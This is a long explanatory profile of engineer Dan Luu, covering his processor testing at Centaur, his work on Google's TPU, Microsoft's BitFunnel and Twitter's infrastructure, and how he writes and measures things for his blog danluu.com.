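# Dan Luu: engineer and author of danluu.com

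## Who is Dan Luu, and what did he learn designing processors at Centaur?

Dan Luu is an engineer who began his career designing and testing processors and later worked at Google, Microsoft and Twitter. Most readers know him through danluu.com, where he has published long essays since September 2013. Programmers read them largely because Luu measures things that other people only argue about, such as how long a computer takes to show a keystroke or how many bugs a person runs into in an ordinary week. When he judges how software companies work, he often compares them with his first employer, Centaur Technology, a small Texas chip firm.

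Most of the career record is his own account. Luu, in *How I learned to program*, gives the dates up to 2017:

- 2005–2013: Centaur Technology, processor design and testing
- Spring 2013: the Recurse Center, a programmers' retreat in New York
- 2013–2014: Google, on the project that became its custom chip for neural networks
- 2015–2017: a third job, at an employer the essay leaves unnamed
- From 2017: the Recurse Center again, and afterwards Twitter

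### Training

Luu studied computer engineering and mathematics in Wisconsin from 2000 to 2003. He chose computer engineering by coin flip and added mathematics because he enjoyed a proof-based first-year calculus course. He was slow to learn programming. A good score on a high-school exam let him skip the two introductory computer science courses, and he says this left gaps in his knowledge that lasted nearly a decade.

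Luu learned more about testing from two internships than from his classes. At Micron, a memory maker, his manager handed him a phone and told him to test it by pressing buttons. He looked for better work and ended up writing a script that automatically checked a flash chip's controller. The following year, IBM put him on a team designing logic for the POWER6, a server processor, and had him check the team's designs with an in-house tool called SixthSense. Luu compares it to a souped-up QuickCheck, a library that feeds a program random inputs and checks that stated properties hold. He concluded that writing one program to generate test cases and another to check the results often works better than writing the cases by hand.

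IBM wanted to keep him, but he went to graduate school because he had decided earlier that he needed a master's degree to get a job designing processor logic. He realized only later that IBM would have given him that job without one. He spent two years on optics, which he describes as fun but of no particular value to him, and then went to Centaur.

### A chip that has to match another company's chip

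Glenn Henry, a former IBM Fellow, founded Centaur in Austin in the spring of 1995. According to Gwennap's *Centaur Trots Off Into the Sunset* (2021), the name came from the first plan for a processor that was half x86 and half MIPS, a rival design, though the firm soon dropped the MIPS half. VIA Technologies of Taiwan bought the company in 1999 and owned it throughout Luu's time there.

x86 is the instruction set of Intel-compatible processors, meaning the operations a program can use and the byte codes that request them. A rival chip must reproduce it closely enough to run existing software, which is a large job. In *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (2019), Goel, Slobodova and colleagues at Centaur counted around 3,400 instruction variants, each encoded in one to fifteen bytes.

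According to Luu, Centaur tried to make its first x86 chip compatible with Intel's by following every detail of Intel's manual, which is thousands of pages long. Where the manual left a result undefined, the engineers did whatever suited their design, as the manual allowed. When the first chip came back from the factory, they found that some compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) produced code that depended on those undefined results, because the results had always come out the same way on Intel's own chips. Strictly speaking, the fault lay with the compilers, but nobody will buy a processor that fails on programs people already have. From then on, Centaur matched what Intel's chips actually did, even where the manual left the result undefined.

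Luu was passing on a company story, since Tom's Hardware's *Intel to Acquire Austin x86 Dev Team from Via Technologies* dates the first Centaur-designed processor to 1997, eight years before he joined. But he knew firsthand the practice that grew out of it. He writes in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* that Centaur did "a fair amount of testing and characterization of Intel CPUs". This work regularly turned up bugs in Intel's products, and the engineers would then debate whether to copy the bug or follow the manual.

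Copying a competitor's unreleased chip can introduce bugs. Centaur once bought a pre-release Intel chip on eBay and built some new features to match it. Before shipping the final version, Intel changed how one instruction, MWAIT, behaved, and Centaur's copy of the old behavior made Windows hang. Luu says the team caught the bug well before Centaur's chip went on sale.

### Eight years at Centaur

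Luu's first role was "regression debug", which meant working out why tests had failed. Some of the tests were newly generated, and others were old regression tests, which engineers rerun to check that a fixed bug has not returned. Centaur gave this work to new hires to teach them x86. The work suited that purpose because most of the tests ran at the level of the whole chip, with real instructions and interrupts fed in from outside, and a failure could lead anywhere in the design.

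Once Luu knew x86 well enough to be bored, he started writing scripts to do the mechanical steps. He couldn't automate the whole process because he barely knew how to program. But he writes that for 99% of failures, he could now identify the bug by glancing at a short summary, where before he might have spent hours. What had been a full-time job now took him 30 to 60 minutes on most days.

He spent the spare time reading technical books and later working on other people's problems, and eventually did nearly everything in chip design. He didn't do circuit design, because its lead did not want a non-specialist in his area, or a few roles that managers thought he was too expensive to do full-time. He interviewed at larger chip companies about once a year, and learned from this how unusual his range was. Those companies valued it but offered him only specialist jobs.

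Henry had a large part in this. He would give Luu a problem slightly harder than Luu thought he could manage, and when Luu objected, Henry would tell him to try anyway. Luu estimates that he succeeded maybe 80% of the time, and says it took him five or six years to stop objecting. He also credits Centaur with teaching him persistence. A programmer can see inside a misbehaving program by adding some tracing code and running it again, but doing the same in a manufactured chip takes about three months per attempt.

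Luu also describes drawbacks to working at Centaur. The company had a policy of not telling people how to do their work. Luu grew tired of its tangled Perl scripts and persuaded half his team to switch to Ruby. Another group moved to Python, and the company ended up maintaining code in three languages. Colleagues did not review each other's code, so he got almost no feedback on his own for eight years.

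### The test system

In 2026, thirteen years after leaving Centaur, Luu wrote the fullest description of how it tested its chips, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He wrote it to explain why he is comfortable with AI agents producing code that no human reviews. The core of the system was randomized testing, also called fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and checks the results, in place of tests written by hand. This was so ordinary at Centaur that people just called these "tests", and called the rare handwritten ones "hand tests".

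By the time Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 logic designers, about 20 test engineers, and about 1,000 machines that filled half a floor of the office and ran tests day and night. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests. When a test failed, one or two engineers determined whether the fault was in the chip design or the test generator, and they fixed the generator if it was at fault. If the chip design had a bug, the test that exposed it was generally added to the regression suite permanently after the bug was fixed. The other 20% of the machines reran that suite, which had grown until a full pass took three months. (If Luu means three months on those 200 or so machines, one pass used about 50 machine-years of computing.) That was too long to wait before each change, so designers ran a much shorter list of tests before committing their work. The short list took about ten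 minutes on overclocked machines that were the fastest Centaur could buy.

Centaur had no unit tests, which check one small component in isolation, and no code review by default, though software companies usually insist on both. Luu says a team that size could never have written enough unit tests to get reasonable coverage, and that tests of the whole chip found more bugs for the same effort. People asked for a review when something looked tricky. A group once read all of the code as an experiment and, as Luu remembers it, found a low single-digit number of bugs. He grants that people who never review code are probably bad at it, but he still thinks the best reviewer he can imagine would find far fewer bugs per hour than the median Centaur test engineer.

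By his count, the result was fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He also estimates how much effort went into testing. Centaur had about as many testers as designers, and it spent maybe 10% of its time in a "freeze", when everyone looked for bugs and nobody added features. Development got half of the other 90%, or 45% of the total effort, and testing got 55%. With no testing, Centaur could have put about 2.2 times (1/0.45) as much work into development.

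Luu's colleagues at the time back up some of this. *Centaur Verification Approach* (Davis, Hunt and colleagues, 2010), a set of slides from the company and the University of Texas, lists more than 100 employees, of whom "roughly 20" wrote the chip's source code and "around 20" worked in validation. These figures are close to Luu's, considering that he gave his from memory long afterwards. The slides also mention a regression suite, but they don't give a machine count or a bug rate, and his argument rests mostly on the bug rate. Centaur's chips also sold in small numbers compared with Intel's and AMD's, so there were fewer users who might hit a rare fault.

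According to the slides, Centaur also employed a small formal verification team, which Luu leaves out of his list of the company's unorthodox practices. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input. One member of the team was Jared Davis, whom Luu praises elsewhere as a wizard at documentation. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) reports that checking the unit that adds and subtracts floating-point numbers revealed a bug affecting exactly one pair of numbers at the highest precision. For that pair, according to the slides, the chip returned twice the correct answer.

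Random testing had almost no chance of finding this bug. Numbers at that precision are 80 bits long, so there are about 2^160, or 10^48, ways to choose two of them. A thousand machines that each tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 10^28 years. A good test generator would favor awkward values over evenly chosen ones, but Slobodová and colleagues still judged the bug practically impossible to find by simulation. Their proof ran in under an hour. By 2011 the team was rerunning a large share of its proofs every night against the latest design.

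Proof couldn't replace the thousand machines either. By 2019 Goel and colleagues had verified complete implementations for only a small subset of the 3,400 instruction variants. Their method checked one instruction at a time, and they say it could miss bugs in the memory system, in the scheduler, and in the way instructions interact in the pipeline. Random tests of the whole chip can exercise all of those. So if Luu is right about Centaur's low bug rate, it came from random testing combined with proofs where random testing was weakest. In his 2026 account, Luu credits only the random testing.

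### How Centaur ended

Luu argues that this economy of effort helped Centaur survive while Intel drove nearly every other designer except AMD out of the x86 market. He writes that Centaur lasted until 2021, when Intel acquired it for $125 million.

Intel did not buy the company, though the sum and the year are right. VIA's *2022 Annual General Shareholders’ Meeting Agenda Book* (2022) describes an agreement covering "the recruitment of certain employees of Centaur", and the auditors list the transaction under the heading "Transfer of Talents". VIA received the money in the fourth quarter of 2021, and it made up 75% of the group's pre-tax profit for the year. According to Tom's Hardware, VIA's finance chief told reporters the deal was not a sale of Centaur or its team. Smith (2021) reported in *VIA To Offload Parts of x86 Subsidiary Centaur to Intel* that Intel confirmed the deal but gave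 no details.

Luu's version is common. Chen also presented the deal as a sale of the subsidiary in *Intel to take over Centaur*, a trade-press report on VIA's stock exchange filing. In practice the difference was small for the people involved, because Gwennap wrote that Henry's design team had become part of Intel, while VIA kept the designs but had no engineers left to support them. The claim about survival is harder to judge. A small payroll surely helped, but Centaur always belonged to a parent company, and it lasted as long as the parent was willing to fund it.

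### Does the method suit software?

Luu argues that software teams should test this way too. He says a team can reach any given level of reliability faster by generating tests at random than by writing them. Teams usually run the same fixed set of tests on every proposed change. Luu asks whether running one test a thousand times in a day is more likely to find a bug than spending the same machine time on a thousand different tests. Framed that way, the case for different tests is hard to dispute. But Luu also cares about catching old bugs when they return, which a fixed set does, and Centaur used a fifth of its machines for that purpose.

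Luu says he has tried the method on every kind of program that anyone has named as a counterexample, and that it worked each time. Programmers tend to object that processors are a special case, with only certain kinds of concerns, and that the method would fail on whatever kind of software they work on. Luu thought this might be true when he first moved into software, but in his experience the objection usually depends on a mistaken idea of how people develop hardware. He also mentions two programmers, Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, who tried something similar and found bugs in their own code, in the three big browsers and in the HTML specification.

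Engineers who approached the problem from software also see the two fields as close. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper about finding faults in processors, notes that anyone with access to a chip's source code could fuzz the model of the chip almost like any other software. This supports Luu's view of the technique, but it does less to answer the objection programmers actually raise, because a technique that moves easily from software to chips may not work equally well on every kind of software.

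A random test is only useful if something can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and here chips and most software do seem to differ. A company that copies Intel's chips can compare its results with an Intel chip's, but most software has no equivalent reference. Teams can still check general properties, such as that the program doesn't crash or that saving and reopening a file gives back the same file. But somebody has to think of those properties, and the tests will miss errors that violate none of them.

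Culture aside, Luu thinks the biggest difference between Centaur and a software company was probably the test engineers. At Centaur they had the same pay scale, promotions and prestige as the designers, and some had specialized in testing for more than 40 years. Software companies have no comparable career path, and he reckons it would take them twenty years to produce such people. A team that adopts random testing without them should not expect Centaur's bug rate. Luu claims only that fuzzing takes little effort to set up and finds more bugs for the same effort, whether a team does a lot of testing or a little. He doubts that effort alone explains the gap in bug rates, which he thinks is something like a thousandfold. If a typical software company declared an emergency and put 55% of its work into testing by its usual methods, he guesses it might halve its bug rate relative to Centaur's.

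## What did he work on at Google, Microsoft and Twitter?

After eight years at Centaur, Luu wanted to work on something other than microprocessors, so he applied for software jobs. He joined Google in 2013 but ended up working on another chip.

### Google: the chip that became the TPU

That chip became the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's custom processor for running neural networks. Andy Phelps, an engineer there, had begun it as a "20% project", Google's term for a project employees do with part of their working time. Luu arrived just as it was turning into a full project and was its second engineer, which he attributes to luck.

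Google built the chip because it calculated in 2013 that speech recognition would force it to double its datacenters if people used voice search for three minutes a day, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Google wanted ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for neural networks.

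A neural network passes data through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the totals. The TPU does the multiplying and adding in a 256 by 256 grid of 65,536 units. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, the grid can do about 92 trillion operations a second. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs flow across it, so a whole row of units can use each input after one read from memory. This saves a lot of power because reading a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

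The first TPU only ran networks that Google had already trained on other hardware. 8-bit whole numbers are usually precise enough for that, and multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Luu says the team started with a long discussion of which core algorithm to use. Once they had one that was fast enough, they wrote design documents for every major module before getting serious about implementation. This took months. With only a decade of experience, Luu was one of the least experienced people in the room, and he found that everyone learned each other's tricks by designing together. It was also easy to change course at that stage, because they only had to erase a whiteboard instead of throwing away code, which can waste years of somebody's work on a large infrastructure project.

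He has since seen a couple of teams on projects of similar size insist on having working code as soon as possible. He says they all ran into massive delays while rewriting it, and a few had to start over. He limits the lesson to infrastructure, where engineers can often predict how useful something will be. For consumer products, he accepts that it may be better to release something small and see whether people want it.

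The TPU supports his case for planning, since Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. But planning pays off more for a chip than for most software, because nobody can quickly fix a mistake after manufacture. For software, his evidence is the few late projects he saw, and he gives no details about them.

Luu left in 2014, and Google put the chip into its datacenters in 2015. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with the Intel processor and Nvidia GPU that Google was using then. On average, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times faster and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The comparison somewhat favored the TPU because the Intel chip was running floating-point code. They estimate that 8-bit code could have cut the TPU's advantage over the Intel chip in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, still a very large gap for two chips of the same generation.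 *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) lists Search, Street View, Photos and Translate among the services that used it.

Luu is not among the 2017 paper's many authors or in its acknowledgments, but its references include two patent applications from 2015 that name him as an inventor. One covers the processor as a whole. Its granted version, *Neural network processor* (Ross, Jouppi and colleagues, 2020), lists Luu with Phelps and five others. The other, granted as *Vector computation unit in a neural network processor* (Thorson, Clark and Luu, 2019), covers the circuitry that applies a function to the totals. Patent Leaderboard's *Dan Luu* lists ten American patents in his name, five under each of these two titles. The patents confirm that he worked on central parts of the design, but the claim that he was the second engineer rests only on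 his own account.

Google's internal tools also impressed him, and many seemed like magic to him. At Centaur, each new hire would find the tools terrible, improve them a lot and move on, and the next would find them terrible again. Still, he doubts that better tools gave Google any business advantage.

### Microsoft: network hardware and BitFunnel

Luu's autobiographical essay gives only the dates of his next job, 2015 to 2017, but other sources show that it was at Microsoft. According to the glossary for BitFunnel, a search index that Microsoft built for Bing, he worked at Microsoft on SmartNIC before BitFunnel, and on the TPU before that. SmartNIC was hardware for network virtualization, which lets many customers' virtual networks share the same physical one. He gave a conference talk on BitFunnel in 2016, and the 2017 paper *BitFunnel* (Goodwin, Hopcroft and colleagues) lists him third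 of seven authors.

Search engines commonly use an inverted index, which stores a list of documents for each word. To answer a query, the engine finds the documents that are on every word's list. BitFunnel instead gives each document a signature, a string of bits known as a Bloom filter. A formula assigns each word a few positions in the string, and a document's signature has a 1 in every position assigned to any of its words. To search for a word, the engine looks for signatures with a 1 in all of that word's positions. This can't miss a document that contains the word, but it can return one that doesn't if the document's other words set the same bits.

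BitFunnel stores these bits in rows, with the first bit of every document's signature in one row, the second bit in the next, and so on. The engine reads only the rows required for the query, and a processor can check 64 documents in one operation. Some rows are shorter because each bit stands for several documents. In a "rank 3" row, each bit stands for eight documents and is 1 if any of them has a 1 there, so a 0 rules out all eight.

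Suppose a tenth of the bits in each row are 1 and a word has three rows. A document without the word then has a one in a thousand chance of matching anyway, which gives about 10,000 wrong results on a machine holding ten million documents. That hardly matters if a million documents contain the word, but if only a hundred do, the wrong results far outnumber the right ones. BitFunnel can therefore use more rows for rarer words.

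BitFunnel built on old techniques. Startin notes in *Blocked signatures* that the paper's references go back to the 1980s, when a million records counted as an enormous database. Goodwin and colleagues write that since the mid-1990s most people had considered signatures inferior to inverted indexes. Bing nevertheless replaced a working inverted index with BitFunnel, mainly to reduce operating costs. According to its public code, BitFunnel is the index behind Bing's "super-fresh, news, and media" results.

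Luu's slides for the 2016 talk show why small gains in efficiency mattered. He assumed ten billion documents, with ten million on each machine, which takes 1,000 machines. Ten such clusters, with three copies of each for safety, take 30,000 machines, which cost $30 million a year at $1,000 each. Doubling the speed would save $15 million a year, and a 2% gain would save $600,000, enough to pay for some of a programmer's time. These are round numbers, and the slides don't present them as Bing's real costs.

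Luu also describes a team lead at his 2015–2017 job who strongly opposed version control, the software that records changes to code and merges different people's work. Luu spent a day or two each week merging changes by hand into his own private copy so that the program would build. The project was still basically successful, which surprised him because he had thought no team could do without version control. He concluded that a team could manage without it, though he still strongly favors it. The job was probably at Microsoft, given the dates, but Luu names neither the company nor the team.

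### Twitter: finding waste in data the company already had

Luu's essays indicate that he worked at Twitter from at least April 2019 to December 2021. He doesn't name his team in them, but says he generally worked on cost, reliability and latency (the delay between a request and its response).

For one early project at Twitter, Luu wanted something small that would teach him how the company's systems worked. A colleague, Andy Wilcox, suggested checking a memory buffer in some of the large services written for the Java virtual machine. Engineers had to choose the buffer's size and usually got it wrong. A buffer that was too small slowed the service down, and one that was too large wasted memory. Luu decided to check every service at once instead.

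Twitter already collected the data Luu needed, but nobody could easily search all of it. The main database only supported dashboards and alerts. A second copy allowed general queries, but they timed out if they covered every service, and the alternative took three to twenty hours to process one day of data. The names were also inconsistent, and he found 94 different ones for this one buffer measurement.

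Luu wrote a job that copied out the 0.01% to 0.1% of the data relevant to performance and stored it in a form that people could query quickly. The result was small enough to keep forever, whereas Twitter deleted the full data after a few weeks. The first version took one day to build. He writes that it immediately revealed a saving in the mid seven figures, and that in the first year he and his colleagues made changes worth mid eight figures a year, or very roughly $50 million.

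These are Luu's own figures, and he doesn't explain how he calculated them. They also include the work of the people who changed each service, some of whom might have found the same waste another way. But the system cost so little that it would have been worth building even if his figures are a hundred times too high.

He also lists his mistakes. He stored some measurements in the wrong number format, which he expected to take up to a week to fix and could have avoided with thirty more seconds of thought. He also made the whole job stop whenever there was unexpected data, so it stopped when one machine's clock was wrong by 3,600 years. He thinks these two mistakes roughly doubled the work he put into the system.

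A related project improved tracing, which records how a single request travels through a company's many services. In *A simple way to get more value from tracing*, Luu credits Rebecca Isaacs and calls himself "a pretty minor contributor", with about a week of work on the system itself. Twitter recorded only a sample of requests, and it decided at random whether to start recording at each call between services. A request might set off hundreds of calls but has only one first call, so most recordings began at or near the end and showed almost nothing. The fix was to decide only once, at the first call.

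Isaacs and her colleagues then put the traces into tables that anyone could query. Engineers could find, for example, which requests made one service call another twenty times as often as it should. Luu estimates that all the work described in the essay took less than two person-years.

### Why services failed at half load

Twitter ran many services on each machine, each in a container that limited how much of the machine it could use. Most services that depended heavily on the processor started to fail when using only about half of their reserved processor time. Luu and Mackey explain why in *The container throttling problem*. Most of the essay comes from an internal document written in April 2019, and Luu added the results in December 2021.

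Linux enforces the limit as a quota of processor time per period, typically 100 milliseconds (ms). Uber's *Avoiding CPU throttling in a containerized environment* gives the quota as the number of cores multiplied by the length of the period, so a container with two cores gets 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms. But the quota doesn't restrict how many cores the container uses at once. If it has 20 busy threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) on 20 cores, they use up the 200 ms in 10 ms, and Linux then stops the container for the other 90 ms. A request that normally takes a few milliseconds has to wait, even though the container has used only what it reserved.

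Twitter's largest and most expensive service had a quota of 20 cores. It failed its load test while using about 8 on average, because its usage sometimes jumped far above 20 for a moment, which made Linux pause it. Luu and Mackey reduced the number of threads, and later tests showed it could handle about twice as many requests. They estimated that this saved mid seven figures a year for that service alone, or low eight figures including its clones.

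Tuning every service by hand would have taken too long, so they listed more general fixes. One was to remove the quotas, but when Twitter had run without them before, most engineers had found it too hard to predict how their services would perform under load.

Two larger projects came out of the document. Vladimir Kostyukov and Flavio Brasil made it easy for programmers to run their own code on separate threads from network traffic. Together with sensible thread counts, this cut costs by 15% to 60%, depending on the service. Xi Yang, who was Luu's intern, changed Linux so that a container could never use more cores at once than its quota. In experiments, this cut the cost of a typical untuned service by roughly half. The two savings can't be added together, because both come from preventing the same stalls.

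With Yang's change, a container that is idle for half of a period can no longer catch up in the other half, so it may get less processor time than its quota allows. Luu thinks this drawback matters much less than the stalls, which could also bring a service down. Requests keep arriving while a container is stopped, so it resumes with more work, uses up its quota sooner and falls further behind.

The problem persisted after Twitter's fixes. *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on choosing the right limit when the limiting mechanism itself is at fault, which fits what Luu and Mackey found. But Twitter's experience without quotas is a reason to be cautious about simply dropping them, and Yang's change shows that a different kind of limit can work.

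Engineers could also miss delays because of where they measured them. Luu points out in *Some latency measurement pitfalls* that most dashboards showed the time recorded on the server running the service, which left out any delay between the server and the program waiting for its answer.

### A decade of cache failures

A cache keeps frequently used data in memory so that a site doesn't have to query its slower database every time. Luu and Yue (2022) searched Twitter's incident records from 2012 to 2022 for failures that involved a cache. They counted six in the most severe class, six in the next and 38 lesser ones. They also describe an incident from 2011, before the records begin.

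Few of the severe failures came from errors in the cache's own logic. Usually a small problem of another kind made itself worse. In January 2014, programs that got no answer from a cache kept opening new connections to it. At about 160,000 connections, the caches stopped accepting more, including those from the monitoring service, which then treated the caches as failed and restarted them. Twitter was down for 20 minutes for users of one datacenter. In the preceding months, engineers had filed five tickets describing conditions that contributed to the failure.

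Luu and Yue found this kind of history repeatedly. In 2011, users who changed their names found them changed back a week later. Twitter spent about two months fixing the immediate causes, but its caches could still hold conflicting copies of the same data until engineers redesigned them, which took about two years. One of the immediate causes was a hardware check that made some machines lose network traffic every 20 hours and 40 minutes. An engineer had noticed it six months earlier, and somebody had marked the ticket as resolved, but the fix never reached most machines. Another was that a single processor core handled all of a machine's incoming traffic. Engineers changed a setting to spread the load, but they later added cache machines without that setting, and in January 2013 the site went down for three and a half hours.

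The counts include only incidents that someone blamed on the cache at the time, and many of the early documents no longer exist. The latest severe incident in the essay is from June 2018, before the earliest document that places Luu at Twitter, so he relied on records and colleagues' memories for the severe incidents. Yao Yue, who was there for the worst years, recalled that at first every restart of a cache server caused what Twitter would later class as an incident of the highest severity. Luu and Yue looked only at caches, so their essay can't show whether other systems also had trouble with unfinished fixes. But Luu mentions that he and Isaacs found the same problem when they studied Twitter's tests of switching traffic between datacenters.

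### After Twitter

Luu's later employment is much harder to trace. His archive page lists the essay *In defense of simple architectures* under April 2022, four months after he wrote about "my team" at Twitter, but doesn't show where he was working by then. In July 2026 Luu mentioned that he works for a company with "a traditional workflow", where a person reviews every fix that his AI tools propose, but he did not name the company.

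## How did danluu.com grow, and how are its essays made?

Luu started danluu.com in September 2013, a few months after his first stay at the Recurse Center (RC). He had heard about RC while applying for software jobs, and his friends thought the comments praising it were fake. Luu writes that he has never had a more enjoyable three months, though RC didn't transform him the way it did many others. He also got regular feedback on his code, which he had missed at Centaur. For about two months he worked with a programmer named Marek, who broke him of several bad habits.

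The first two posts were about Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Luu wrote 43 public posts in 2014 and 2015, most of them about software or about hardware from a programmer's point of view. By the end of 2015 he was also writing about company culture, and in 2016 about hiring and pay. His posts on the new subjects were popular too. *Blog Archive by Popularity*, an undated ranking of his older posts, lists a guide to how processors have changed since the 1980s first, an essay on how organizations get used to broken practices second, and "Verilog is weird" 29th.

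In 2017 he went back to RC for a break after leaving his third job. He analyzed 80,000 online games of the board game Terra Mystica and data from the New York subway, but mostly didn't write up that work. He also measured the latency of computers, keyboards, terminals and websites, and wrote up the results. He then published nothing between December 2017 and February 2019, and only two posts in 2019.

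He had not stopped writing, though. In June 2017 he had begun separate posts for his supporters on Patreon, a site where readers pay writers directly, and he wrote eleven of those in 2018. After a busy stretch that included the essays on Twitter's systems, Luu published no public essays between October 2024 and July 2026, but he posted nine pieces for paying readers from November 2024 to June 2026. Four were benchmarking exercises, and others were about poker chips and the earthquake safety of Vancouver condos. He ended the gap in public essays with a long piece on testing with coding agents.

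### Readers and money

In *About danluu.com*, Luu says the site gets "millions of hits a month" and that professors commonly cite it in their courses. The page is undated, he doesn't explain how he counts hits, and one reader can produce many of them. He attributes the traffic to a shortage of understandable technical explanations. He says most of his coworkers know nearly everything on the site but don't blog.

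When one of Luu's posts is on Hacker News, a popular link site for programmers, he gets roughly twice his normal traffic, so on an ordinary day most of his visitors must come some other way. He once compared his traffic with that of the blogs his employer paid "developer evangelists" to write, and found that in many months his site had more than all of theirs combined. He later interviewed engineers about company blogs at three firms with good ones and three with poor ones. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, the main difference was how many approvals a post needed and how fast they came.

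Luu tried to turn writing into a job. While at RC he asked a few companies whether they would create a role for a programmer who mainly writes, and their answers convinced him that they wouldn't value it as highly as programming. In 2015 he estimated what he could earn on Patreon from the incomes of three better-known programmers there, and assumed he would make less than any of them. He now lists this among his serious errors, because long, "boring" essays earned far more than he expected. When he moved his Patreon link to the top of each post and mentioned it on Twitter, his Patreon income rose within a couple of weeks by about as much as one of the three, Eric Raymond, made there in total. He gives no dollar figures.

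### Writing long essays

Luu compares himself with Julia Evans, another programmer whose blog got going in September 2013. By the time he paused at the end of 2017, the two had written about the same number of words, but Evans had spread hers over roughly ten times as many posts. Luu thinks her approach attracts more readers, but he writes long posts because many of his subjects don't fit in short ones. His 5,800-word essay on branch prediction, which is how a processor guesses what a program will do next, prepares a programmer with no hardware background to read a current research paper. He says that in 1,000 words he could have explained only that branch prediction exists.

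He also gives up some readability on purpose. Paul Graham, the investor and essayist, once wrote that nerds like towns where people walk around smiling. Luu objects that a reader can only accept or reject a statement like that. He prefers to give his evidence and the cases where it doesn't apply, so that people who disagree can see which step they disagree with. As a result, his sentences are long and have many qualifications. When a draft reader asked him to remove a double negative, he refused because the positive version meant something slightly different.

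Sean Goedecke, an engineer whose own blog is widely read, makes the opposite choice and leaves out most caveats. In *Writing a tech blog people want to read*, he says he thinks they bury the point, and that careless readers ignore them anyway. He still names Luu and Graham together as roughly the style he aims for, though Luu sees the two very differently. Luu more or less concedes that leaving out caveats makes writing more popular, since people like confidence, but he isn't trying to maximize readers.

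When Luu started the blog, he put as little work as possible into setting it up, because he had seen many blogs whose only post announced the blog. He published only when he had something worth publishing, and he dropped a target for monthly writing time once he saw he didn't need one. He wanted his own site because Twitter had recently bought and closed Posterous, a fashionable blogging service, breaking every link to it. His one regret is choosing Octopress, the software his friends were using at the time. It was so hard to install that people held group sessions to do it, and it soon took a full minute to build a site of a few posts.

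Luu thought his prose was clumsy, so he hired a professional editor to help with that rather than with spelling and grammar. He applied the comments mainly to his next post instead of polishing the old one. Later he started using more examples because Ben Kuhn, one of his draft readers, suggested it. He had given only a couple of examples in an essay about how easy it is to become better than 95% of the people who do something, and many readers assumed he meant the level of a chess grandmaster.

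For feedback on his arguments, he relies on a group of people whose judgment he trusts. If one of them finds a draft interesting, he ignores anyone who calls it boring, but he takes any objection to the reasoning seriously. He avoids most other comments, which he says got worse as his audience grew. He knows that choosing whom to listen to can create an echo chamber. To guard against this, he looks at the advice his critics give other writers, where he has no stake, and checks whether it is bad in the same way as their advice to him.

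### Timing a keystroke

"Computer latency: 1977-2017" began with Luu's suspicion that modern computers felt slower than the ones he used as a child. He distrusts such impressions, so for a few months he carried a high-speed camera and filmed whatever devices he came across, including some that people donated.

Most of the measurements came from an iPhone SE filming 240 frames a second, or one every 4.2 ms. On each computer Luu pressed a key in the default terminal, the window for typing text commands. He counted the time from when the key began to move until the screen had finished drawing the character. Anything faster than 40 ms he filmed again at 1,000 frames a second. He repeated each test, rounded the result to the nearest 10 ms and left the settings as close to the defaults as he could, because almost nobody changes them. The Mac Observer reprinted his results in full, including these:

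| Computer | Year | System or display | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | original | 30 ms |
| TI-99/4A | 1981 | original | 40 ms |
| Custom PC (Intel Haswell-E) | 2014 | 165 Hz | 50 ms |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | original | 60 ms |
| Custom PC (Intel Haswell-E) | 2014 | 60 Hz | 80 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Linux, 60 Hz | 90 ms |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | default | 100 ms |
| Custom PC (Intel Haswell-E) | 2014 | 24 Hz | 140 ms |
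| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Linux, 30 Hz | 170 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 | 2017 | Windows, 30 Hz | 200 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | original | 300 ms |

Luu estimates that a packet of data takes 190 ms to travel around the world, less time than a PowerSpec computer running Windows needed to display a typed letter.

Luu explains the Apple's speed by following the signal from key to screen. The Apple's keyboard checks its keys about 556 times a second, while many modern keyboards check theirs only 100 to 200 times. A keyboard must also wait for the switch to stop bouncing before reporting a press. Altogether, he calculates a delay of less than 9 ms for the Apple's keyboard and 18 to 30 ms for typical modern ones.

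On the Apple, one simple program writes the character directly into the display's memory. A modern system passes it through several programs, each of which may have to wait its turn. Andy Matuschak, who used to work on iOS, gave Luu a list of more than a dozen steps between a touch and the screen. Matuschak estimated that the real work takes only a few milliseconds and that most of the delay comes from waiting and handoffs.

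The display adds the last part of the delay. A screen refreshes at fixed times, so a change waits half a refresh interval on average. The average wait is 8.3 ms on the Apple's 60 Hz tube, which then lights up almost at once. On a 144 Hz flat screen it is only 3.5 ms, but Luu's own screen took about another 10 ms to change color, though its maker advertised 1 ms.

The custom PC let him estimate how much delay came from queued pictures. Each refresh lasts 41.7 ms at 24 Hz and 6.1 ms at 165 Hz. The delay was 90 ms shorter at 165 Hz, and waiting half a refresh explains only about 18 ms of that. The other 72 ms is about twice the difference between the two refresh times, so the system was probably holding two finished pictures in a queue before showing them. The total delay would then be 2.5 refreshes plus a fixed delay of about 36 ms. This formula predicts 78 ms at 60 Hz and 57 ms at 120 Hz,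 and he measured 80 and 60.

Luu would name complexity if he had to pick one cause of the delays, but he doesn't think people can simply remove it. The handoffs let many programs share one machine, and a programmable keyboard chip is slower than a dedicated one but cheaper to design for. Engineers who got delays back down to early-1980s levels, as Apple did with the iPad Pro, generally added more complexity.

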